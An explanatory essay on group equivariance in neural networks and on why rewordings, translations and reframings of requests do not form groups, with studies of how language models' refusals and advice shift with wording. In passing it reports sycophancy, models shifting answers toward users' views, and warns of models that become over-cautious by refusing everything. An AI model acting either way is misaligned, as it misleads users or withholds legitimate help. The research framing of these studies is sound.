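# Why group equivariance does not deliver paraphrase invariance in language models, and what can be used instead

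## What a group is and how a network can be built to respect one

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The same request can reach it in different wordings, in another language, or with the same facts told from another side, and people who work on AI safety would like the model's decision to stay the same across these variations. Mathematicians call this property invariance, and ordinary training does not guarantee it.

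In some other fields, engineers build invariance into the design of a network. For example, they can design a network that predicts a molecule's energy so that rotating the molecule does not change the prediction at all. This holds for every molecule, including kinds absent from the training data. The design relies on an algebraic structure called a group. Rotations form a group, and so do reorderings of a list, but rewordings of a sentence do not form one in any obvious way.

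Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists, and the intermediate numbers are the model's activations. From the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When f stands for a language model, x is therefore a sequence of tokens, and f(x) is a table of next-token probabilities or a decision derived from that table.

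### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set G of transformations with a rule for composing them. Write gh for "do h, then g". Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the standard four conditions:

- Closure: if g and h are in G, so is gh.
- Associativity: (ab)c = a(bc). Transformations that one carries out in sequence satisfy this automatically.
- Identity: G contains a member e that changes nothing.
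- Inverse: every g in G has a partner g⁻¹ in G that undoes it.

The turns of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Without the 180-degree turn, closure fails, because two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn. Shifts of a picture to the right, by any distance including zero, satisfy closure, but the nonzero shifts have no inverses in the set, since only a shift to the left would undo them. The smallest nontrivial group has two members, the identity e and a swap s of two items, with ss = e.

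A group action specifies what each member of a group does to an input. It assigns to each g and each input x an input g·x, such that e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x). The second condition means that applying h and then g to an input gives the same result as applying the single member gh. The same group can act differently on different kinds of object. For example, a rotation turns the arrow that represents a velocity but leaves the speed unchanged.

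The orbit of x is the set of all inputs produced by applying members of G to x. Under the swap, the orbit of the pair (1, 3) contains (1, 3) and (3, 1), while the orbit of (2, 2) contains only itself. Any two orbits are either identical or disjoint. If y is in the orbit of x, closure means that every input reachable from y is also reachable from x. An inverse leads back from y to x, so the same holds in the other direction, and x and y have the same orbit. Each input therefore belongs to exactly one orbit.

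### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under G if

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every x,

which amounts to saying that f takes one value on each orbit. It is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in G and every x.

The dot on the right is the action on outputs, which may differ from the action on inputs. If every member of G leaves every output unchanged, the second equation becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. For example, a molecule's energy should be invariant under rotation, while the forces on its atoms should be equivariant because they are vectors that turn with the molecule.

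Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks*, point out that the definition behind these equations requires only a way to compose transformations, not an identity or inverses. We can therefore write f(g·x) = f(x) even for a family of transformations that is not a group. The group conditions start to matter when we try to build an f that satisfies the equation.

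### Construction by averaging

Take any function f with numerical outputs, however badly behaved, and a finite group G with |G| members. Define a new function F by running f on every transformed copy of the input and averaging the results:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), with the sum over all g in G.

F is invariant, and the proof takes one line. For any h in G,

F(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·(h·x)) = (1/|G|) Σ f((gh)·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(k·x) = F(x).

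The second equality follows from the rule for actions. The third renames gh as k, which works because G is a group. Closure ensures that each gh is in G, and inverses ensure that each member of G appears exactly once. If gh = g′h, multiplying on the right by h⁻¹ gives g = g′, so no member appears twice. Any k in G equals gh when g = kh⁻¹, so none is missing. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order.

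The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂² changes under the swap, giving 11 for (1, 3) and 7 for (3, 1). F averages these two values, so it gives 9 for both inputs.

The proof can fail when the operations do not form a group. Suppose we average over only the identity and the quarter-turn r. For a picture x, the average covers f(x) and f(r·x). For the turned picture r·x, it covers f(r·x) and f(r·(r·x)). The two averages share one term, but the other terms need not be equal, because the set lacks the half-turn r·r and so is not closed. Now take the identity and an operation z that replaces every number in the input with zero. This set is closed, since zeroing twice is the same as zeroing once, but z has no inverse, because the original numbers cannot be recovered. F(x) is the mean of f(x) and f(0), whereas F(z·x) is just f(0). Averaging halves the gap between the two outputs but does not remove it.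 An average over a set that is not a group may still make the output vary less, but it does not guarantee invariance.

Applying g⁻¹ to each output f(g·x) before averaging makes the result equivariant instead, when the action on outputs is linear, as a rotation of arrows is. Both kinds of average require one run of the network per member of the group, and groups grow quickly. Ten items, for example, have 3,628,800 orderings. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that for large or continuous groups, one has to approximate the average with a finite set. Instead of averaging, one can also convert each input to its canonical form, a fixed representative of its orbit, before running the network.

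### Construction by constrained weights

The other standard method leaves the input alone and restricts the network. A linear layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights:

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂

y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

Suppose we require that swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. After the swap, the layer's first output is b·x₁ + a·x₂. This must equal the old second output, c·x₁ + d·x₂, for all x₁ and x₂, so c = b and d = a. The other output gives the same two conditions. The weight matrix therefore has rows (a, b) and (b, a), with two free parameters instead of four. The weight a sets how much each output depends on the input at its own position, and b sets how much it depends on the other input.

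Stacking such layers preserves equivariance, because f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)). Applying a nonlinear function to each number separately also preserves it, because the function treats both positions alike. Adding up or averaging the final outputs then gives an invariant answer. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds models of program code this way, with equivariant layers below and an invariant predictor on top.

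Making every layer invariant from the start would discard information that later layers may need. An invariant linear first layer can compute only multiples of x₁ + x₂, so it cannot distinguish the pair (1, 3) from (2, 2). An equivariant layer with a = 1 and b = −1 instead outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Applying ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers by zero) and summing the results gives |x₁ − x₂|, which is invariant under the swap and does distinguish the two pairs. Cohen and Welling (2016) make the same point about images in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, where they note that a network cannot tell from invariant features whether the parts are in the right arrangement.

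Their paper introduced the general form of the two-weight layer, the group convolution. Index the inputs and outputs of a layer by members of G and compute

out(g) = Σ in(h)·w(g⁻¹h), with the sum over all h in G.

The weight depends only on the step from g to h. For the swap group, with w(e) = a and w(s) = b, the formula gives the layer above. For the group of shifts, it gives the ordinary convolution that image networks had used for decades. Cohen and Welling extended it to quarter-turns and mirror images and reported the best result at the time on a benchmark of rotated handwritten digits, an error of 2.28%. They cite earlier work that averages functions over a group, and *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of equivariance back to a 1978 paper by Amari.

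Theory has since made this construction look close to unavoidable. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reports a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant under the group if and only if it has a convolutional structure. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network as a whole is equivariant, then its layers are too, for some action on the intermediate activations, after removing neurons that play no part in the computation. The proof assumes that two parameter settings that compute the same function differ only by symmetries of the activation spaces, such as a relabelling of neurons. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network, but it remains an open problem for those with ReLU.

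### What the guarantee is worth

Both constructions guarantee how the network behaves on every input. The two-weight layer doesn't need to be tested on sample pairs, because its rows, (a, b) and (b, a), are enough to show that swapping the inputs always swaps the outputs. The usual substitute for such a construction is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training set, but Pei and colleagues stress that even a model trained on every transformation in question is not guaranteed to be invariant to them.

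Many developers nevertheless do without the guarantee. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Its developers dropped the built-in equivariance of its predecessor to simplify the architecture. Lippmann and Hamprecht attribute the wider trend to equivariant layers running slowly on standard hardware and needing careful tuning. They say the evidence conflicts on whether built-in symmetry is worthwhile, and they advise against any blanket rule.

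In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can learn invariance from augmentation alone. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to classify three-dimensional shapes from transformed copies. It learned invariance to rotations, shifts and changes of scale from few copies. It struggled with transformations that distort angles even after many copies, and on one of the two datasets it had more difficulty with rotations and shifts combined than with either alone. Because invariance learned from training is only approximate, they report an invariance error, which they define as the average divergence between the class probabilities for an original and for its transformed copy.

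The evidence for building symmetry in comes from physics problems. Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how rigid bodies move and collide. Augmentation let the ordinary one catch up when data were scarce, but the equivariant one had lower error at every computing budget they tried. They measured these budgets in theoretical operations, and real training times could differ by a factor of ten for the same count. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap that widens with scale. In their fits, ten times the computation cut the error of an unconstrained network by a little over a quarter and that of the most strongly equivariant one by about 60%. Adding a penalty for asymmetry to the unconstrained network's training did not make its error fall faster with computation. They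 tried only one simple penalty, at academic scale, so the result doesn't settle how well symmetry can be learned. But it is evidence against the assumption that a large enough model will learn the symmetry just as well by itself.

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the group exactly before they began. That is the first entry on the list of what the constructions need:

- A group known in advance. The average runs over its members and the weight pattern follows from its composition rule, so neither can begin without it. Petrache and Trivedi observe that in language one usually cannot assume such knowledge, because outside formal languages and toy tasks the rules are not explicit and may have many exceptions.
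- An action that one can compute on any input. For a rotation this is a matrix multiplication. For text it would be a procedure that takes any token sequence whatever, typing errors and fragments included, and returns one definite sequence for each g, with (gh)·x = g·(h·x) holding every time.
- Layers that respect the action. ReLU commutes with a swap but not with a rotation of arrows: a half-turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU flattens to (0, 0), whereas ReLU followed by the half-turn gives (−1, −1). Even careful designs leak. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traces violations in networks designed for equivariance to such pointwise functions, mainly through aliasing, an error that comes from representing a continuous signal on a grid. Transformers start out with one exact symmetry, since self-attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted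 average of values from the others, commutes with every reordering of its inputs. Language models need word order, so their designers add position information and break that symmetry on purpose.

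## Which invariances safety asks for, and what exactly should stay fixed

The requirement is easy to state for molecules, where rotating the molecule must not change the energy the model outputs. It is harder to state for text because a language model outputs a whole reply, and parts of that reply can change with the wording of the prompt, as when a casual question gets a casual answer. The part that should stay fixed is a property a reader can extract from the reply, such as whether the model refused.

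We call this smaller thing the decision and write d(x) for the decision in the model's reply to a request x. Invariance means d(x′) = d(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in ways that the requirement lists. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of this that works without a group. It uses a relation R between requests and a relation S between replies, and requires that whenever two requests are related by R, their replies are related by S. A pair scores 0 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it breaks it. If R means "one is a rewording of the other" and S means "both replies contain the same decision", the requirement is an invariance. If S means "one reply is a translation of the other", it is an equivariance. The drawback of this freedom is that somebody has to judge for each pair whether R and S hold.

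Because a language model samples its tokens, it can refuse a request on one run and help with the same request on the next. Strictly, then, the requirement is that a refusal be as likely for x′ as for x. A model that refuses half the time under both wordings meets this requirement, even though its replies to the two wordings will differ in half of all paired runs.

Safety work mostly asks for four invariances of this kind:

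| What changes in the request | What must not change | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: other words for the same request | The decision to refuse or help; the factual answer | The wording of the reply |
| Language: the same request in, say, German | The same as for paraphrase | The language of the reply |
| Framing: the same facts from the other side | The risk judgement; the recommendation | Which side of the facts the reply mentions first |
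| Irrelevant cue: the user's stated opinion | The factual answer; the judgement | Whether and how the reply addresses the opinion |

### Paraphrase

When a request has a right answer, we can use that answer to define sameness of meaning. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) count a rewording as meaning-preserving if it has exactly the same correct solutions as the original problem. They gave seven models several versions of 19 science problems and scored each reply by its similarity to a reference solution. The most stable model's score stayed nearly constant in 79.6% of cases. Because the score also depends on the reply's phrasing, which need not stay fixed, some of the changes in the remaining 20.4% may be harmless.

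Refusals have no reference solution, so a researcher has to hold the request fixed and compare the model's decisions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on models that an organisation can run itself. The researchers put a statement of legal authority before each request, for example that the user is a lawyer. They reworded only that statement, matching its length and style, and counted refusals out of 200. The two wordings of the lawyer statement gave 11 and 12 refusals for a Llama model, while the count for a model called Apertus rose from 34 to 57.

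The researchers asked whether claims of authority raise refusals under either wording, and they do. The Apertus numbers look worse for paraphrase invariance, because at least 23 of the 200 decisions differed between two statements with the same meaning, though part of the difference may be chance variation between runs. Llama's nearly equal totals don't prove that its decisions were stable, because a request that the model newly refuses and one that it newly answers cancel out in a total. The comparison therefore has to be made request by request.

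*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) sets up such a comparison on a larger scale, with 2,000 requests and five paraphrases of each, to find harmless requests that a model accepts in one phrasing and rejects in another. Its rewriting strategies include changes of register and the "softening or hardening" of keywords. This causes trouble for R, because a competent judge might or might not accept "get past a lock" and "break a lock" as the same request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) contains a clearer case. It uses a model to rewrite phrases in graded steps, to see how far a phrase can drift from the original and still set off a refusal, and the second step drops the word "legally". A model may be right to treat a request with "legally" differently from one without it.

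### Language

A German question should get a German answer, so invariance of the whole reply would be the wrong demand. Write τ for translation into German and f(x) for the reply. What we want is

f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)) for the reply, and d(τ(x)) = d(x) for the decision.

The first equation is an equivariance and the second is an invariance. Equality is too strict for the first, since a sentence has many good translations and translation has no exact inverse. The most we can require is an acceptable translation.

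A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Alignment from equivariance II*, turns this into a test of a model's moral views. Critics had pointed out to its author that small changes of wording can lead a model to represent the same moral statement quite differently. The author's answer was to look for views that survive translation. In the short version, one asks the model an English question of the form "should I do X?", has the same model translate the question into German, and asks it the German version. If it answers "yes" to the one and "ja" to the other, it counts as language-equivariant on that question. For questions that need a longer answer, the post gives seven steps:

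1. Ask the question in English.
2. Record the English answer.
3. Tell the model to translate the question into German.
4. Ask the model the German question.
5. Record the German answer.
6. Ask the model whether the two answers are reasonable translations of each other.
7. If it says yes, count it as language-equivariant on that question.

The author hopes that the questions which pass will show what a model means, independently of how it puts things.

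The test is weak because the model being tested also translates the question and judges the answers. Suppose a model would advise against some action in English but in favour of it in German. If its German translation makes the action sound worse than the original does, it may advise against the action in both languages, and the test misses the inconsistency. Even if the answers do differ, a model that tends to agree can still approve the mismatch at step 6. A bad translation can also make a consistent model fail. The yes/ja version is safer because anyone can compare "yes" with "ja", but it still depends on the model's translation.

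Pres and colleagues defend using language models as judges, arguing that checking whether two replies agree is much easier than writing them. This is a fair argument for using some model as the judge, but it does not help much when the judge is the model under test, because that model's misunderstanding of a German word would affect the question, the answer and the verdict.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses separate systems to translate the prompts, answer them and judge the replies. Google Translate produces the translations, the researchers fix every version in advance, and all the models receive the same text. Another language model judges each reply, with a second one as a check. It answers yes or no to whether the reply refuses or deflects, and to whether it contains usable harmful detail. Asking both questions is sensible because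 a reply can open with an apology and then give the harmful detail anyway. The researchers instruct the judge to ignore tone and to accept a reply in any language, which comes close to a definition of d. They use a separate prompt to check whether each new version kept the intent of the original.

Even a flawless language test measures only agreement. A model that answers "yes" and "ja" to a proposal for embezzlement passes.

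### Framing

The standard example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C.

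A and C describe the same outcome, and so do B and D. All four programs have the same expected result, 200 survivors. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to how people value gains and losses. If saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, a one-third chance of it is worth less than the certain 200. If 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of them is less bad than the certain 400. They hold that rational preferences should not reverse in this way, just as the relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves.

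Language models do something similar. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four problems on this pattern, each with 600 units at stake and worded in both frames. Given only the problem text, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. GPT-4.1, for instance, chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. These were older models that had to answer immediately, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the one model that had such a setting. They cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which the frame affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

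Reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested advice rather than gambles. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and stated the chance of a good outcome at four levels and in three ways (as a gain, as a loss or neutrally), which makes 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was close to that average at 33.4%. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. The models' risk ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were on average 0.285 higher under the loss wording.

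The size of the problem depends on the choice of d. If d is the three-way recommendation, framing changes about a third of the decisions. Someone who cares only about outright reversals could call the same models almost invariant. Zhang and colleagues also ran some prompts three times each on three of the models. Answers differed more often between the two frames than between repeats of the same frame, so chance alone does not explain the changes.

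### What a choice of frame can tell the listener

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a rational listener need not ignore the frame. The listener learns both a fact and how the speaker chose to put it, and speakers do not choose their wording at random. Two descriptions can therefore be logically equivalent, meaning that each is true exactly when the other is, but not information-equivalent, because a listener can infer different things from each.

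The argument needs only Bayes' rule. Suppose speakers can describe the same fact with frame A or frame B, and let C be a background condition that matters to the listener. If speakers use A more often when C holds than when it does not, then hearing A makes C more likely than hearing B does. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, give the example of research teams: people are more likely to mention the success rate of a generally impressive team than that of a weak team with the same rate. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 strong teams and 50 weak teams all succeeded in 60% of their projects. Speakers mention the success rate for 40 of the strong teams and 20 of the weak ones, and the failure rate for the rest. A listener who hears "60% success" should then put the chance that the team is strong at 40 in 60, or 67%, while a listener who hears "40% failure" should put it at 10 in 40, or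 25%. A funder who prefers the team described by its success rate is therefore not making a mistake.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about food labels, where "75% lean" can suggest that ground beef is usually less lean than that. Sher and McKenzie conclude that two descriptions must lead to the same decision only if they are information-equivalent.

It is unclear how far this justifies the students' choices in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie have good evidence that frames leak information when they describe a single attribute, such as a success rate, but they treat choices between a sure thing and a gamble as an open question. *On glasses half full or half empty* argues that we must establish how people interpret the options before calling their choice irrational. For example, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader who takes it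 to mean "at least 200" is considering a better option than C.

The reply also affects how to read the measurements on language models. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, fixed templates produced both frames, so the frame carried no information about the case, but the model has no way to detect this. If people who distrust a treatment tend to write about its failure rate, a model trained on their writing could reasonably treat a loss frame as a sign of distrust. When a patient asks about a treatment, that sign is mostly evidence about the patient, so it may justify a more reassuring tone but is poor grounds for a higher risk rating. A doctor's choice of words may also be evidence about the treatment, because the doctor may know something that the figure leaves out.

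### Irrelevant and informative changes

The same reasoning gives a usable test for any change to a request. Let θ stand for whatever the decision ought to depend on: the true answer, the risk of the treatment, or what the user intends to do. A change from x to x′ is irrelevant if it leaves a careful reader's beliefs about θ where they were,

P(θ | x′) = P(θ | x),

and informative if it shifts them. A small shift need not alter the decision. If a model should refuse once the chance of serious harm passes 10%, a rewording that moves the estimate from 1% to 2% changes nothing, while one that moves it from 8% to 12% does. Near such a limit, a slight difference in meaning can be a good reason for a different decision, and a near-paraphrase can contain one.

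Which features of a prompt are relevant depends on the decision. An angry tone is irrelevant to a question about the boiling point of water, so the answer should not depend on it. In a request for a former partner's home address, the same tone may reveal intent, and a model would be less safe if its refusals could not depend on it. *Alignment from equivariance II* leaves it to the people in charge to decide what counts as a detail in each context. A formula cannot replace their judgment, because someone has to choose θ.

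Users' opinions are the hardest case in practice. Models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained about its sycophancy. In Pres and colleagues' version of the requirement, R relates requests that mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and S relates answers that mean the same. The usual test keeps the task fixed, varies the user's stated view, and measures how far the answer moves towards it.

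That test counts every change of answer as a fault, even when the change is an improvement. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong on its own, but switches to the correct answer when the user remarks "I think it's 42". The switch violates the requirement, and making the model keep its error would satisfy it. Training against cues can teach a model to disregard correct ones. Whether an opinion is a mere cue also depends on who holds it, since a neurologist's opinion about a drug is much stronger evidence than a layman's hunch.

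Pres and colleagues want a model to use legitimate context, but not to vary its answers with a user's perceived race, gender or class where these have no bearing on the task. In the legal-authority experiment, models refused questions about crime more often when told that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court, which should, if anything, have made them refuse less. Making the models invariant to such statements would remove this fault, but it would also prevent them from using the statements properly.

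A model can easily be invariant without being useful. For example, a model that refuses every request has all four invariances in the table. Pres and colleagues warn of models that avoid contradiction by becoming overly cautious, and they consider it an open question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid. A specification should therefore also list changes that must be able to alter the model's decision.

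### A specification for one request

The example below uses a request for medical advice because all four invariances apply to it. Its last row needs a tolerance, which the tester should set before seeing results. Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, set theirs before most of their runs. A model passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between frames lay within 10 points of zero.

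| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "My doctor has offered me a new migraine drug. It works for 60% of patients. Should I take it?" |
| Decision d | The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) and a risk rating from 1 to 5 |
| Paraphrase | "I could try a new drug for my migraines. My doctor offered it, and it helps 60% of patients. Is it a good idea?" Same d; the wording of the reply is free. |
| Language | The request in German. Same d; the reply is in German. |
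| Framing | "It does not work for 40% of patients." Same d; the reply may mention either figure first. |
| Irrelevant cue | Adds "I have a feeling it's a bad idea." Same d; the reply may address the feeling. |
| Assumptions | The user, not the doctor, chose how to state the figure. The feeling rests on no knowledge of the drug. |
| Changes that may alter d | "It works for 6% of patients." "I am pregnant." "My neurologist thinks it's a bad idea." |
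| Who makes and judges the versions | A translator and a judge other than the model under test, with people checking a sample |
| Invariance error | The share of pairs with different recommendations, compared with the share among repeats of the same request; the average change in the risk rating; a tolerance for each |

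## Text transformations that do form a group

A few text transformations form groups, and for these a language model can have the same exact guarantee as a network that predicts molecular energy. The table lists the group and action for four of them.

| Change | Group | What one member does to the text | How the output should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a list | All orderings of K options or documents | Puts the items in another order | The chosen item stays the same |
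| Reordering program statements | Permutations that keep the pattern of dependence between statements | Moves the statements | The judgement about the program stays the same |
| Swapping words within a class | Permutations of, say, four verbs | Replaces every verb by its partner | The matching words in the output change in the same way |
| Renaming | Permutations of the names of one type | Replaces every name by its partner, all at once | Names in the answer change in the same way |

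The first two call for invariance and the last two for equivariance.

### The order of answer options

The options P, Q, R and S of a multiple-choice question can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The decision is the content of the chosen option, not the letter that labels it, so it should be the same in all 24 orders.

An invented model gives the options P, Q, R and S weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, doubles the weight of whichever option comes first, and divides by the total to get probabilities. In the order PQRS, P gets 6/10 and Q gets 2/10, so the model picks P. In the order QPRS, Q gets 4/9 and P gets 3/9, so it picks Q. Each option comes first in six of the 24 possible orders, and averaging the probabilities over all 24 gives about 42% for P, 29% for Q and just under 15% each for R and S. Shuffling the options beforehand only changes the sequence in which the same 24 prompts are run,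 so the average stays the same.

This average takes 24 runs of the model, and longer lists need far more. Averaging over only the cyclic shifts PQRS, QRSP, RSPQ and SPQR takes four runs, and each option still takes each position once. For the invented model this gives the same averages as all 24 orders, because only the first position affects it. But suppose a model favours Q whenever Q comes directly after P. Three of the four shifts of PQRS contain that pair and none of the shifts of QPRS does, so the average depends on which order the list started in. The shifts form a group, and averaging over them guarantees invariance only under shifts.

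Real models are quite sensitive to the order of options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) tested ten decision models, which read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single run. Developers use such models inside larger systems, for example to choose an agent's next tool. The paper compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tried. On a set of hard knowledge questions, that share was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than the average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, the gap on another dataset was 2.2% with four options and 55.8% with 151. Part of that increase comes from the measure, because the number of orders tried equaled the number of options, so a longer list gave a model more chances to fail. Size helped little. On the knowledge questions, the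 gap was only about three points smaller for a model with 27 billion parameters than for one with 2.2 billion.

Liu and colleagues then compared eight remedies on one model of their own. Training on reshuffled options had little effect. Averaging over several option orders helped but required several runs. Tree attention worked best and needs only one run.

In an ordinary language model, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the activations for the second option depend on the text of the first. Under tree attention, an option's tokens attend only to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option. Position numbers also restart for each option, as if it came straight after the question, so its activations are the same wherever it appears in the list. A final token then attends to all the options. This step doesn't reveal their order either, because attention sums its inputs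 without regard to order, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes of a similar design.

A model trained with tree attention matched the average accuracy of the ordinary model. Switching tree attention on in a model trained without it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. A stricter design, which encodes each option without even the question as context, lowered accuracy substantially.

Two earlier designs show why this is difficult in a general language model. *Set-LLM* (2025), by Egressy and Stühmer, starts by removing the position numbers and the rule that tokens may only draw on earlier ones. This makes the model independent of the order of the options, but also of the order of the words, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Two further changes restore word order within each option while leaving the options unordered.

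The other difficulty is that tokens in separate branches cannot attend to each other. *RoToR* (2025) criticizes designs that isolate list items for this reason, and describes an alternative, PINE, which computes attention for each item as if it were last in the list, so that it can draw on all the others. Isolation may matter more for documents, whose contents a model often has to combine, than for short answer options.

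A guarantee of permutation symmetry is appropriate only where someone has decided that the order of a list doesn't matter, because the architecture cannot determine this. In a multiple-choice question, an option that reads "both A and B" changes its meaning when the options are reordered, unless the software also updates the letters. The order of documents may also carry information if they are arranged chronologically.

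### The order of program statements

In a computer program, `x=2; y=4` does the same thing as `y=4; x=2`, so a bug-finding tool should give the same result for both. But `x=2; x=4` and `x=4; x=2` leave `x` with different values, so the tool should not be invariant to every reordering.

The set of all harmless reorderings of a program's statements need not form a group, because it may not be closed under composition. In the program `x=2; y=4; z=x+1`, swapping the first two statements is harmless, and so is swapping the last two. But swapping the first two and then the last two gives `y=4; z=x+1; x=2`, which uses `x` before it has a value.

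SymC, the model of program code by Pei and colleagues, uses a smaller set of transformations that does form a group. An analysis program builds a graph whose points are the statements and whose arrows show which statements depend on which, for instance because one reads a variable that another has written. The group consists of the graph's automorphisms, the permutations of the points that leave the pattern of arrows unchanged. In x=2; y=4; z=x+y, swapping the first two statements is an automorphism, because each has one arrow to the third.

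To respect this group, SymC adds to each attention score a number that depends on how the two statements are connected in the graph. An automorphism leaves these numbers unchanged, so the layer is equivariant under automorphisms but not under every permutation. Averaging at the end makes the answer invariant, as in the two-weight network.

Pei and colleagues tested the design by asking models to predict a function's name from its code, before and after a reordering that didn't change what the code does. SymC never changed its prediction. CodeLlama changed 18% of its predictions and GPT-4 changed 43%, yet GPT-4's accuracy score only rose from 30.3 to 30.7. As with the refusal counts for Llama, a total can stay stable while many individual results change. SymC also had the highest score on this task, although it was much smaller than CodeLlama and had no pre-training.

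The guarantee covers only transformations in the group. On other rewritings that preserve a program's behaviour, such as turning one kind of loop into another, CodeLlama did better than SymC at predicting names. Some rewritings cannot belong to any group. Pei and colleagues give the example of deleting code that has no effect, which turns many different programs into the same one, so no inverse can recover the original.

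### Swapping words within one class

The group approach to natural language began with the very small language of SCAN, a test that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. In SCAN, a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. In one version, "jump" appears only on its own in the training data but within longer commands in the test. A person who understands "walk twice" has no trouble with "jump twice", but ordinary networks did badly on this version.

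Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed that this ability to recombine words is a form of group equivariance. For example, a shift g could replace walk with look, look with run, run with jump and jump with walk, and do the same to the output words WALK, LOOK, RUN and JUMP. Repeating g gives a group of four members. If f is the translation, equivariance requires f(g·x) = g·f(x). A network that satisfies this and translates "walk twice" correctly must also translate "jump twice" correctly, because the two commands are in the same orbit.

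The network meets the requirement by sharing weights. It represents each verb by four rows of numbers, one for each member of the group, and all four verbs have the same rows in shifted order. It therefore never has to learn "jump" separately. Gordon and colleagues used the same principle to build equivariant versions of the other parts of a translation network.

A single shift changes every verb in the command at once, so the network can generalize from "walk after run" only to "look after jump", "run after walk" and "jump after look". With the starting command, that makes four of the 16 commands of this form. "Walk after look", for example, is in another orbit. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) removed most of this limit with a model in two parts. The first part determines which input word each output word comes from, using only the class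 of each word, so "walk left after run" becomes "verb, direction, after, verb". The second part translates single words and is equivariant under the shift. Once the first part has learned the correct matching, each verb can change independently of the others. Early in training, the 16 commands fell into four groups of four, with equal probabilities within each group. Later, all 16 had the same probability.

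On the "jump" test, the model of Gordon and colleagues scored 99.1% and that of White and Cotterell 100%. On a similar test with the phrase "around right", they scored 92.0% and 100%. But on a test that requires longer outputs than the training data contain, they scored only 15.9% and 28.5%. A swap never changes the length of a command, so a short command and a long one are never in the same orbit. A word swap also can't turn "walk and jump" into "jump after walk", although both commands mean the same actions. White and Cotterell also list a 2020 system that scored 100% on all these tests without such a group in its design.

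The group in these experiments contains controlled changes of meaning, such as changing "walk twice" to "jump twice", and equivariance guarantees that the output changes to match. This is useful for learning a language from few examples, but it does not make a model treat two wordings of the same request alike.

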